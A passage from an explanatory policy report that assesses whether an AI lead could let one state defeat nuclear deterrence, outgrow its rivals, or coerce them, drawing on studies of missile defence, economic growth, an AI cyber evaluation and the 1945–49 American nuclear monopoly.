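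A state that feared losing its leaders in an attack could also let more people order a launch. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that passes launch authority to officers in a bunker if the leadership stops responding. North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack endangering its command system would trigger a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". Such arrangements make a disarming strike harder, but they also make an accidental war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

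### Stopping the missiles that survive

The US interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles would be of little use against a large arsenal. There are 44 of them, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead and their failures were independent, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all.

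AI could help design cheaper interceptors and coordinate them, but the main requirement is a huge amount of equipment. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, waiting to hit missiles soon after launch. The United States studied a smaller version in the 1980s, as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, and dropped it because of the cost. At any moment most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the world. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could destroy about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, but far fewer modern missiles, which finish their climb sooner.

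A shield of that size couldn't stop a full Russian attack, but it might stop what remained of an arsenal after a first strike had destroyed most of it. Pimpale and the essay both describe this as its real use. It is also why rivals worry about a shield even when it is obviously too weak to protect a country by itself.

A defender can build more missiles, add decoys or use hypersonic weapons that change course unpredictably. It can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon notes that people smuggle large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that a desperate state might try to do the same with small nuclear weapons.

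### Limits on any intelligence

Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues' volume, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, argues more generally that a state with AGI would need either a successful first strike or a nearly perfect defence to overturn nuclear deterrence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, however clever the AI is.

Fearon objects to debates that assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. If one person proposes air-gapping the command network, another can reply that the AI will brainwash the staff. No policy could protect against every power people can imagine. Fearon thinks it is more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do.

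An AI could not predict a choice that a defender makes at random. If a general flips a coin in private to choose between two plans, an AI might be able to calculate the result from the coin's exact motion, but it would have no way to measure that motion. A navy could choose its submarines' patrol routes in the same way, and an AI would still have to find the submarines even if it had read everything the navy ever wrote.

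AI also could not reliably predict the outcome of a first strike, because it would be a complicated event that happens only once. Engineers can learn from an air traffic system's failures because it runs every day. In a first strike, sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned through thousands of steps on the first attempt. AI could build better simulations of a strike, but these would rest on assumptions about the rival's equipment and behaviour. Without real attacks to compare them with, it would be hard to tell whether the simulations had become more accurate or were still wrong but more convincing.

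Organisations also have to fund a new weapon, build it and train troops to use it. People in those organisations have different interests and don't share everything they know. This seems the weakest of Fearon's limits, since an AI that ran much of the design and production could avoid many of the resulting disputes. It would still depend on governments for permission, money and land.

Fearon draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which reaches a stronger conclusion about combining data from different sensors. Geist uses theoretical computer science to argue that no AI could solve the version of this problem that a disarming strike requires, and that quantum computers might not help. If two sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the two lists. A third sensor with ten detections raises the number to about 13 trillion, and decoys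 raise it further by adding detections to every list.

Sensor data is still useful, because a computer can often find a good answer to such a problem without checking every possibility, and most military operations need only a good answer. But an attacker who has to find every submarine needs an answer much closer to perfect, and the defender can arrange its decoys to make the problem as hard as possible. Geist's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that an attacker could guarantee a disarming strike than to doubt that one could succeed by luck.

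Much of Fearon's case gives good reasons why an attacker couldn't be confident of success, but a strike could succeed even if nobody had good grounds to expect it to. Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan such an attack in cold blood. A more likely danger is a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A defender can't fully test its retaliation either, but it needs far less certainty than an attacker does, because even a modest chance of losing several cities should deter most attackers.

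Fearon allows one exception, for an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders or officers. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests a milder version, in which a very persuasive AI might talk leaders out of retaliating. According to the essay, leaders with good AI advisers of their own would probably resist, because they would trust those advisers more and the advisers would only have to argue for the truth. A country without such advisers would be more vulnerable.

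### Why a large lead might be enough

Pimpale agrees that a disarming strike is very hard today. The attacker would have to prevent launch on warning, find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that these obstacles have held because of the cost of overcoming them, and that AI could lower that cost.

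The argument depends on how much each side must spend to offset the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins easily. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost the same, the advantage would shift to the side building the shield.

Those prices are only illustrative, and they are based on a hundredfold cut in cost. Pimpale forecasts that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, which would leave an interceptor at $1 million. The two sides would then spend the same amount if one interceptor were enough for each missile, but the defender would probably need more than one.

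Even a tenfold cut in costs requires AI to do more than replace researchers. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their total on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, the cost of making and launching the products would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent.

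Pimpale has a partial answer, since production costs include engineers' salaries and parts whose prices reflect earlier research. A star tracker, which helps a satellite determine its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. But mass production also lowers such prices by spreading the cost of research over more units, so a country already building tens of thousands of identical interceptors would save less on each one from cheaper research. Robots could cut the remaining costs, but Pimpale's forecast doesn't rely on them.

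AI could also make a strike easier to contemplate. Cold War planners used very large warheads because their missiles were inaccurate, and they expected fallout to kill millions. If AI reduced missile errors to a few metres, an attacker could use much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that deaths might then be in the tens of thousands. That might weaken a leader's moral objections, but any of the rival's weapons that survived would endanger the attacker's cities as much as before.

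### Speed, warning and acceptable damage

Much of the disagreement is about whether the attacker could build its new systems before the defender adapted. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, suggests that the defender might adapt too slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine, it notes, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI made research ten times faster, an attacker might do ten years of research in one year, while the defender was still building its submarine.

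The attacker also has to build hardware. Pimpale estimates that new satellites would take at least a year or two to build even with very good AI, and that the whole project would take two to five years once a country had a sufficient lead. A new submarine would take at least five to seven years, so a defender that relied on new submarines would probably be too late.

But the leader would have to keep its lead in AI until it had finished building and launching its satellites. A rival only a few months behind would soon have AI as good as the leader's is now, and could use it to design decoys and find flaws in the satellites years before they were all in orbit. The leader might stay far enough ahead if its AI kept improving at an accelerating rate, but probably not if it made only one sudden jump.

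Many countermeasures also take much less time than building a submarine. A country can put up netting, send its trucks out of their garrisons and keep more submarines at sea without inventing anything. Generous and colleagues propose preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They concede that this could start a destabilising arms race.

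Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether the rival can see the attacker's progress. The rival would see thousands of new satellites or a seabed covered in sensors, and would have time to respond. It might get no warning if better software for analysing data the attacker already collects suddenly let the attacker find most of the rival's launchers. Software can't intercept missiles, though, so the attacker would still have little protection against missiles from any launchers it missed.

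This causes a problem for Pimpale's scenario. The easiest strike is a surprise attack in peacetime, when the rival's launchers are in their garrisons and most of its submarines are in port. The rival is unlikely to leave them there if it sees another state putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit. Pimpale considers disguising some of the equipment, for example by hiding weapons among satellites presented as data centres, but recognises that a single spy could expose the plan. An open build-up avoids that risk and might persuade the rival to give in without a war, but it gives the rival years to prepare.

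The two sides also differ on how much damage an attacker would accept. Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume that most leaders would want near-certainty before they attacked. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of China's roughly 600 warheads would still leave about 30. Pimpale thinks much depends on whether the attacker would tolerate losing a city or two, and suggests that authoritarian governments and countries already at war might. In the example with 100 launchers, accepting two survivors raised the chance of success from 37 to 92 per cent. A reckless leader might therefore attempt a strike on today's enemies that a cautious leader would never try, and would need a smaller lead in AI to do it.

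### Which arsenals are most exposed?

The nuclear states differ in where they hide their weapons, how quickly they might launch them and whether they have good AI of their own. The details below come mainly from Pimpale's longer study.

| Arsenal | Forces that can hide | Plans for launching | AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Submarines spread across the deep ocean, usually eight or nine at sea; no truck-based missiles | Launch on warning allowed, but past policy was to wait for a nuclear explosion | Leading |
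| Russia | Submarines in waters guarded by its navy; truck-based missiles | Moving towards launch on warning; Perimeter as a backup | Very weak |
| China | Submarines in guarded waters, noisier than Russia's; truck-based missiles | Moving towards launch on warning | Close behind the United States |
| Smaller nuclear powers | Fewer weapons and fewer kinds of them | Varies | Mostly weak |

American submarines would be the main obstacle for a Chinese attacker, which would have to search whole oceans for them. An American attacker would know roughly where to look for Chinese submarines but would have to get past the ships and aircraft guarding them. China also has fewer warheads than the United States to spare for uncertain targets. The Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 by 2030, up from about 600 in 2025.

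*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably couldn't disarm China even if it won the race to AGI. China's arsenal is smaller than Russia's, but its AI industry could help it respond to each new American system. As long as the United States was unsure it would succeed, China would have time to protect its forces further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think that undermining a rival's deterrent might require a very large and very sudden lead.

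Russia is in the opposite position, with a large and varied arsenal but little AI of its own. It could hold out for some time by hiding its weapons and building more. Its prospects would get worse if the leader's technology kept improving for many years, unless China or another country supplied Russia with AI.

Smaller arsenals are more vulnerable because an attacker has fewer weapons to find and fewer missiles to intercept. But the attacker would still need to destroy or intercept nearly all of them. North Korea has far fewer warheads and a much smaller economy than the United States, but Fearon judges that its nuclear forces already make it quite secure against invasion.

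To gain a strategic monopoly, the leading state would have to overcome the deterrent of every rival, including its rivals' allies. A Chinese attack on the United States might bring in Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons and a treaty commitment to treat an attack on one NATO member as an attack on all. If a state had a 90 per cent chance of disarming each of three rivals, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of disarming all three would be about 73 per cent. It could try to disarm them one at a time, but the first attack would give the others strong reason to put their forces on alert.

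## Could a state dominate while its rivals keep their nuclear weapons?

A country that couldn't disarm its rivals might still gain subnuclear dominance by becoming far richer, better armed or more influential than them. This would require less capable AI than a disarming strike would, since the leader could fail against some targets and still end up far ahead. It is harder to tell how much a nuclear-armed rival would concede to a country it could still destroy.

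### Outgrowing everyone else

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised pulled away from the rest. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a much faster divergence, with robots taking over physical work, economic growth reaching tens of per cent a year, and the leader's economy leaving its rivals' far behind within a decade.

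If growth is that fast, a decade is about right. Take two economies of equal size, one growing at 30 per cent a year and the other at 3 per cent. After t years the first is (1.30/1.03)^t times as large as the second, or about 1.262^t. The ratio reaches 10 when

t = ln 10 / ln 1.262 ≈ 9.9 years.

By then the fast economy is about 13 times its original size and the slow one is a third larger than it was. At lower growth rates the gap takes much longer to open:

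| Leader's growth (rival at 3%) | Twice the rival's size after | Ten times after |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 19 years | 64 years |
| 10% | 11 years | 35 years |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 15 years |
| 30% | 3 years | 9.9 years |

The first row is based on a RAND simulation in which full use of AI agents added 3.8 percentage points to growth. Nobody knows which row to expect. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares forecasts of American output up to 2035, and in the most sceptical ones the world is barely different from today's.

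The example also assumes that the rival keeps growing at 3 per cent for the whole decade. If it adopts the same technology and starts growing at 30 per cent too, the ratio between their outputs stops rising. A rival that starts three years late ends up with half the leader's output. If it starts four months late, which is about how far Chinese AI models trail American ones, the leader's output is only 8 per cent larger.

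Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a reason why the gap might keep widening even if both countries had the same technology. An economy today can't use its output to make more workers. With AGI and robots it could, and the extra labour would produce more output, which would pay for more labour. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. The essay uses the formula

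Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k measures how strongly size feeds growth. Suppose one economy starts 10 per cent larger than another, which is growing at 3 per cent. After 20 years it is still only 29 per cent larger. After 30 years it is 11 times as large. But by that point its output is doubling in less than three months, and a few months later the formula gives it infinite output. Some physical limit would have to stop it first, perhaps before the large gap appeared.

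Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if everyone got AGI at once, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. It thinks an American lead in AI could raise the country's share that far, because Britain's share rose eightfold during its industrialisation and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The comparison seems generous, because Britain's share peaked at about 9 per cent by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, and a small country can draw on the rest of the world for food, cotton and customers in a way that a country producing most of the world's output can't. A bloc could more plausibly outgrow the rest, since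 the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. Copying is easier than inventing, which is how Japan and later China grew so quickly. American AI would also be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are abroad. A German factory could use an American AI to redesign its production line and start making robots. Those robots, and the ones they built, would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to ban some of its own companies' most profitable sales. Forethought thinks the most likely version is a group of allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips so that it can outgrow authoritarian countries. Even then, the allies might worry that a smaller group among them would later do the same to the rest.

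A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects copying to matter less, because people leak, spy and change jobs at human speed while the leader's technology would improve much faster. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or maybe months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Both conditions seem doubtful if other countries could see that it was about to overtake them.

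A company might also try it. In Forethought's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories that double every month. After nine months it owns $512 trillion worth, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. Forethought first estimated a doubling time of about a year. At that rate, the company's stock wouldn't double in nine months. But in a later note, Forethought calls faster doubling more plausible after an intelligence explosion.

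### What holds growth back

Even an economy with unlimited AI labour needs electricity, metals and somewhere to put its factories. *Catchup growth technical note*, from the American grant-maker Coefficient Giving, models an economy in which machines help produce more machines. Its growth depends on how much people invest, how fast machines wear out, and whether land, energy or materials run short. If each unit of output needed a fixed amount of electricity and the grid could grow by only 10 per cent a year, the economy couldn't sustain faster growth than that. A tenfold lead would then take 35 years instead of ten.

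The United States and China are short of different things. In an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, summarised in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt describe the United States as having the best chips and models but an ageing grid and too few minerals, while China has plenty of electricity and factories but lacks the most advanced chips. The American shortages would slow the growth that the United States could get from a lead in models. China could build robots faster if it had the AI to run them.

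Many people who work on national security think adoption of AI matters more than any of this. Senior officials and experts interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) often named it as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet and colleagues add that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic growth have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, a clock for merchant ships, let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest historical case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that America overtook Britain largely because its many mechanical engineers spread new machinery through the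 whole economy, even though other countries led much of the science at the time.

A delay in adoption alone can be very costly. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares countries to cyclists who reach a downhill stretch one after another. The distance between them grows even though the time between them stays the same. In the essay's central scenario, late adoption leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would otherwise be.

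The case for adoption is weaker when countries can't get the technology. Britain couldn't stop Americans from copying its machines, but a government that kept its best AI on its own servers might prevent rivals from adopting it, at least for a while. Adopting AI may also take less work than adopting electricity did. Factory owners took decades to rebuild their plants around electric motors, whereas an AI that can do an office job could also plan the reorganisation. So invention matters more if the inventor can keep its technology to itself, though it would then lose much of the income from selling it.

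### What a larger economy buys

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt think a great power can afford any two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to afford all three. In 2024 the United States already spent more on interest ($881 billion) than on defence ($874 billion). A country that borrowed heavily to lead in AI, and then grew at 6.8 per cent instead of 30, might have to give up some of its alliances to pay its debts.

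Suppose the growth does happen, and the leader's economy becomes ten times as large as its rival's. If the leader spends 3 per cent of its output on its armed forces, the rival has to spend 30 per cent to match it. That is a wartime level of spending, which the United States exceeded at the height of the Second World War. With a hundredfold gap, matching the leader would be impossible. But a rival that only wants to deter an invasion doesn't need to match the leader's forces, which is why Fearon thinks a larger economy gives a state little advantage against a nuclear-armed rival.

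The American economy is already about ten times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates, and about four times after adjusting for Russia's lower prices. The United States and its allies imposed heavy sanctions when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but Russia went on fighting for years, and its nuclear weapons helped keep NATO's forces out of the war. Sanctions have a poor record more broadly. The 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* counted 115 cases and judged about a third of them at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed those successes and accepted only five.

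A much richer country could still arm its allies, pay neutral states to take its side, and win any contest that depends on production. If it kept growing, it could also afford equipment that is too expensive today, such as the 100,000 orbital interceptors in Pimpale's scenario. Economic dominance that at first left rivals' deterrents intact might therefore eventually undermine them.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks those in the AI race how a marginal advantage in models would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances would matter so little by comparison. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise warns in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* that winning the AI race does not guarantee economic or military benefits. It asks for a theory of victory, an account of how the AI would lead to the result its owner wants.

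### Winning without crossing the nuclear threshold

One such theory relies on superior conventional forces. A country with far better drones, missiles and targeting could sink an invasion fleet, enforce a blockade or take a disputed island in days. Its rival would have to accept the loss or threaten nuclear war, and few governments would risk their cities over a small piece of territory.

The more a rival cares about what it is losing, the more believable its nuclear threats become. States with weaker armies have also adopted such threats as policy. For much of the Cold War, NATO expected to lose a purely conventional war in Europe and planned to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan relies on the same kind of threat against India's larger army today. If AI gave one country overwhelming conventional forces, its rivals would probably threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier. That country could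 still win a long series of peripheral disputes, and the gains might add up to a great deal. But each dispute would carry some risk of nuclear war, and the risk would grow as the disputes got closer to a rival's own territory.

### Cyberattack

A state could use a cyberattack to do damage deep inside a rival's territory without sending soldiers there. The best recent evidence on what AI can do in such attacks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat one of the institute's earlier networks, which was small and weakly defended.

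The institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour the institute hadn't seen in its earlier tests.

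Attacking 10,000 such networks at $168 each would cost about $1.7 million, roughly the price of one cruise missile. Money would no longer limit how many targets a state could attack. Even an attacker who got into only half of a rival's power companies could do enormous harm.

But the test was a long way from crippling a country. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of its limits. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, so we can't tell from the result whether the models could have stayed hidden, or kept their access once noticed. It was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. The institute had also switched off OpenAI's safeguards for public use, although this matters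 little for a state that controls the model. The institute itself regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

Zero Energy also imitated the office network of a research company. To stop trains or damage turbines, an attacker has to understand the machinery the computers control, which differs from site to site. The attacker also has to break into many sites unnoticed, strike them all at the same moment and then keep the systems down. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but workers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. AI might make such attacks far larger and repairs far slower, but nobody has tested that against a country that was fighting back.

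The defender can use AI too, and could run the same $168 search on its own network before an enemy does. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to benefit more for now, because defenders can't use AI as freely. At that time nobody had seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. Two months later the NCSC reported one. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers were using cheap open models and exploiting only known weaknesses. A monopolist's advantage would have to come from having better AI than everyone else, and in cyber that lead may not last. AISI's tests found that in 2025 the best open models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber skills. A later comparison found a narrower gap, though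 it predated the biggest recent jumps.

A cyberattack large enough to force a government to surrender might also lead to nuclear war. In its 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the Pentagon reserved the right to consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on American infrastructure. An attacker would have to do enough damage to make the rival give in, but not so much that the rival decided its survival was at stake.

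### Political influence

A state that leads in AI could also try to get its way by changing what people in other countries want. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes democracies as particularly vulnerable to mass manipulation. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 foreign elections between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) backed one side, and estimated that this added about 3 percentage points to that side's vote. A swing of that size can decide a close election, but it doesn't turn a country into a client state, because the winner still has to deal with a parliament, an army and voters who may change their minds.

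An AI that persuades people one at a time might work much better than leaflets and secret payments, but it would favor China over the United States. A Chinese campaign could target tens of millions of American voters, whereas an American campaign would have to get past Chinese censors and then influence a small number of officials who never face a competitive national election.

Dependence may be a more reliable form of influence than persuasion. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that the United States and China can make other countries depend on their AI without forming alliances or using force. A country whose banks and hospitals ran on American models would hesitate to oppose the United States. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power by one measure and China had 15 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance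 of Power*. The European Union, India, Japan and others hope to develop parts of the AI supply chain so that they depend less on either country.

This could bring a leader bases, votes at the United Nations and access to minerals. It would work much less well on China or Russia, which would avoid running anything important on American models. A leader can also depend on its rivals. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals in many motors and magnets. The United States cut tariffs and suspended some of its own export restrictions in the deal that eased the curbs, even though China was behind in AI.

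### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years, until the Soviet Union's first test on 29 August 1949. If a monopoly on a decisive technology gives a state control over its rivals, the United States should have had that control during those years.

For most of that time the American arsenal was tiny. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None of the 50 was assembled, and a crew of 39 needed more than two days to put one together. About 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied the plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but concluded that it wouldn't by itself make the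 Soviet Union surrender or keep its army out of Western Europe.

American diplomats gained little from their country's monopoly on the atomic bomb. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviets more flexible about Eastern Europe. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded nothing on Romania or Bulgaria. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Chinese Communists had nearly won their civil war by the time the monopoly ended.

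In June 1948 Stalin went further and blocked the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, where the United States, Britain and France had garrisons. President Harry Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. They were the type that had bombed Hiroshima, but none of the planes he sent could carry an atomic bomb. The Western allies supplied the city by air with about 2.3 million tons of food, coal and other goods, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

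The Berlin blockade is evidence for both sides of the argument. The American nuclear monopoly didn't stop Stalin from starting it, and the airlift seems to have done more than the bombers to end it. But Soviet forces didn't shoot down the transport planes or march into West Berlin, which they could easily have taken, and fear of atomic war may be part of the reason. The Soviet withdrawal from northern Iran in 1946 is just as hard to interpret. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. At most, the bomb seems to have helped the United States hold what it already had. The US government never used it to demand that the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe or stop its own bomb programme, although some Americans proposed a preventive war.

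### Do nuclear weapons help states make demands?

Four years of one rivalry is a small sample, so political scientists have looked for patterns in larger ones. The two best-known studies were published in the same journal in 2013 and seem to contradict each other.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up. Threats by states with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for states without them. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and because using one over a modest demand would harm the attacker so much that the target doesn't believe the threat.

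In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig looked at 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The side with more warheads got its way a little over half the time, and the side with fewer about one time in six. Kroenig sees these crises as contests of risk-taking. Neither side wants a nuclear war, but the side that would suffer less in one will accept a greater risk of it, so the other tends to back down first.

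Both findings can be right because the studies measure different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only attempts to change the status quo, while a state in Kroenig's data can also win by defending it. Defending is usually easier, as in Berlin. Kroenig's sample is also small, and it counts some crises several times because more than two nuclear states took part. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that the repeated entries aren't separate evidence.

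Sechser and Fuhrmann's own figures have a different problem, since a feared state may get much of what it wants without threatening anybody. Imagine a nuclear state that wants 100 concessions. It gets 50 by asking, then threatens force over the other 50 and wins ten of them. Only 20 per cent of its threats succeed, but it ends up with 60 concessions. A state without nuclear weapons might get 20 by asking and win 32 per cent of the remaining 80 by threats, ending up with about 46. Their later book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), examines individual crises and finds few clear cases of successful nuclear blackmail. This makes it less likely that the low success rate only reflects which threats states choose to make, but concessions that nobody had to demand would still be hard to find.

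### How far the comparison reaches

Coercion was easier in one respect in the late 1940s than it would be with a future AI lead, because the Soviet Union couldn't have destroyed a single American city, while Russia and China could now destroy dozens. Even so, the United States got very little from the Soviet Union.

In other respects the comparison understates what AI might do. The United States took years to build 50 bombs, while a leader in AI could copy its best software onto every chip it owned within days. And if Sechser and Fuhrmann are right that nuclear threats fail because the weapons are too destructive to use, their result may not carry over to AI. A threat to shut down a rival's ports for a week is much easier to believe than a threat to destroy its capital. The leader could shut the ports down, let them reopen, and threaten to do it again. The poor record of sanctions suggests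 that believable threats often fail too, but no past sanctions did the kind of damage that a very advanced AI might.

If Kroenig is right that the side that expects to lose less in a nuclear war gets its way more often, AI could help a state coerce a rival without completely disarming it. Better missile defences and better tracking of launchers might cut the leading state's expected losses from 50 cities to ten. Starting a war would still be irrational, but in a crisis the rival might think the leading state was now willing to run a greater risk, and give in sooner.

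How long a lead lasts also matters. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably test a bomb in mid-1953, but the American monopoly ended about four years before that. If only one country had 30 per cent annual growth, for as long as the American monopoly lasted, its economy would end up about two and a half times the size of a rival's that had started out equal. That is a smaller lead than the United States had over the Soviet Union in 1950, when its economy was nearly three times as large by Maddison's estimates.

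## What would make a claim of AI supremacy believable?

The United States proved it had atomic bombs by destroying two cities with them in August 1945. A country that gained a similar advantage from AI would find it harder to convince its rivals. Much of the advantage would lie in software the rivals couldn't see, and using it against them might start the war that the leading country hoped to avoid.

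### Why words prove little

War is expensive, so two states that agreed on who would win should both prefer a settlement that reflected the likely result. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states sometimes fight anyway. Part of the answer is that each state knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to misrepresent that strength.

Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each of them 10. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 70 from a war and its rival can expect 10. Any settlement that gives the leader between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than fighting. But if the rival believes the leader's chance is 30 per cent, it expects 60 from a war and will concede no more than 40, so the leader does better by fighting.

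The leader could try to prevent this by telling the rival about its AI. But a leader whose chance was only 30 per cent would make the same claim, because a rival who believed it would concede up to 90 instead of 40. The rival therefore has little reason to trust either leader.

A strong state may also prefer to hide its strength. Fearon's example is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders expected to win easily, while Japan's military chiefs put their own chances at about even. Japan couldn't explain its plan to the Russians without ruining it, because the plan relied partly on surprise. A country whose AI had found a way to track its rival's missile launchers would have the same problem.

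### How far should a demonstration persuade?

A rival learns more from a costly signal, an act that a bluffer would find too difficult or expensive to copy. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If M is the claim that the leader really has the advantage and D is a demonstration, then

odds of M after seeing D = odds of M before × P(D | M) / P(D | not M).

Suppose the leader shuts down one of its rival's air-defence radars for an hour. The rival started with a credence of 10 per cent that the leader's claim of supremacy was true, which is odds of 1 to 9. It thinks a state with real supremacy would give such a demonstration 80 per cent of the time and a bluffer 20 per cent of the time, perhaps by bribing the radar's operators. The demonstration is four times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds rise to 4 to 9. The rival's credence is now 4/13, or about 31 per cent, so it still thinks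 the leader is probably bluffing.

A test that bluffers rarely pass has a much larger effect. The table gives the rival's credence after a successful demonstration, if a real leader would still give one 80 per cent of the time:

| Credence before | Bluffer succeeds 20% of the time | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 45% | 89% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |

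Making a real leader more likely to succeed at the demonstration helps far less. If a real leader always succeeded and a bluffer still succeeded 20 per cent of the time, credence would rise from 10 per cent to 36 per cent, rather than to 31 per cent.

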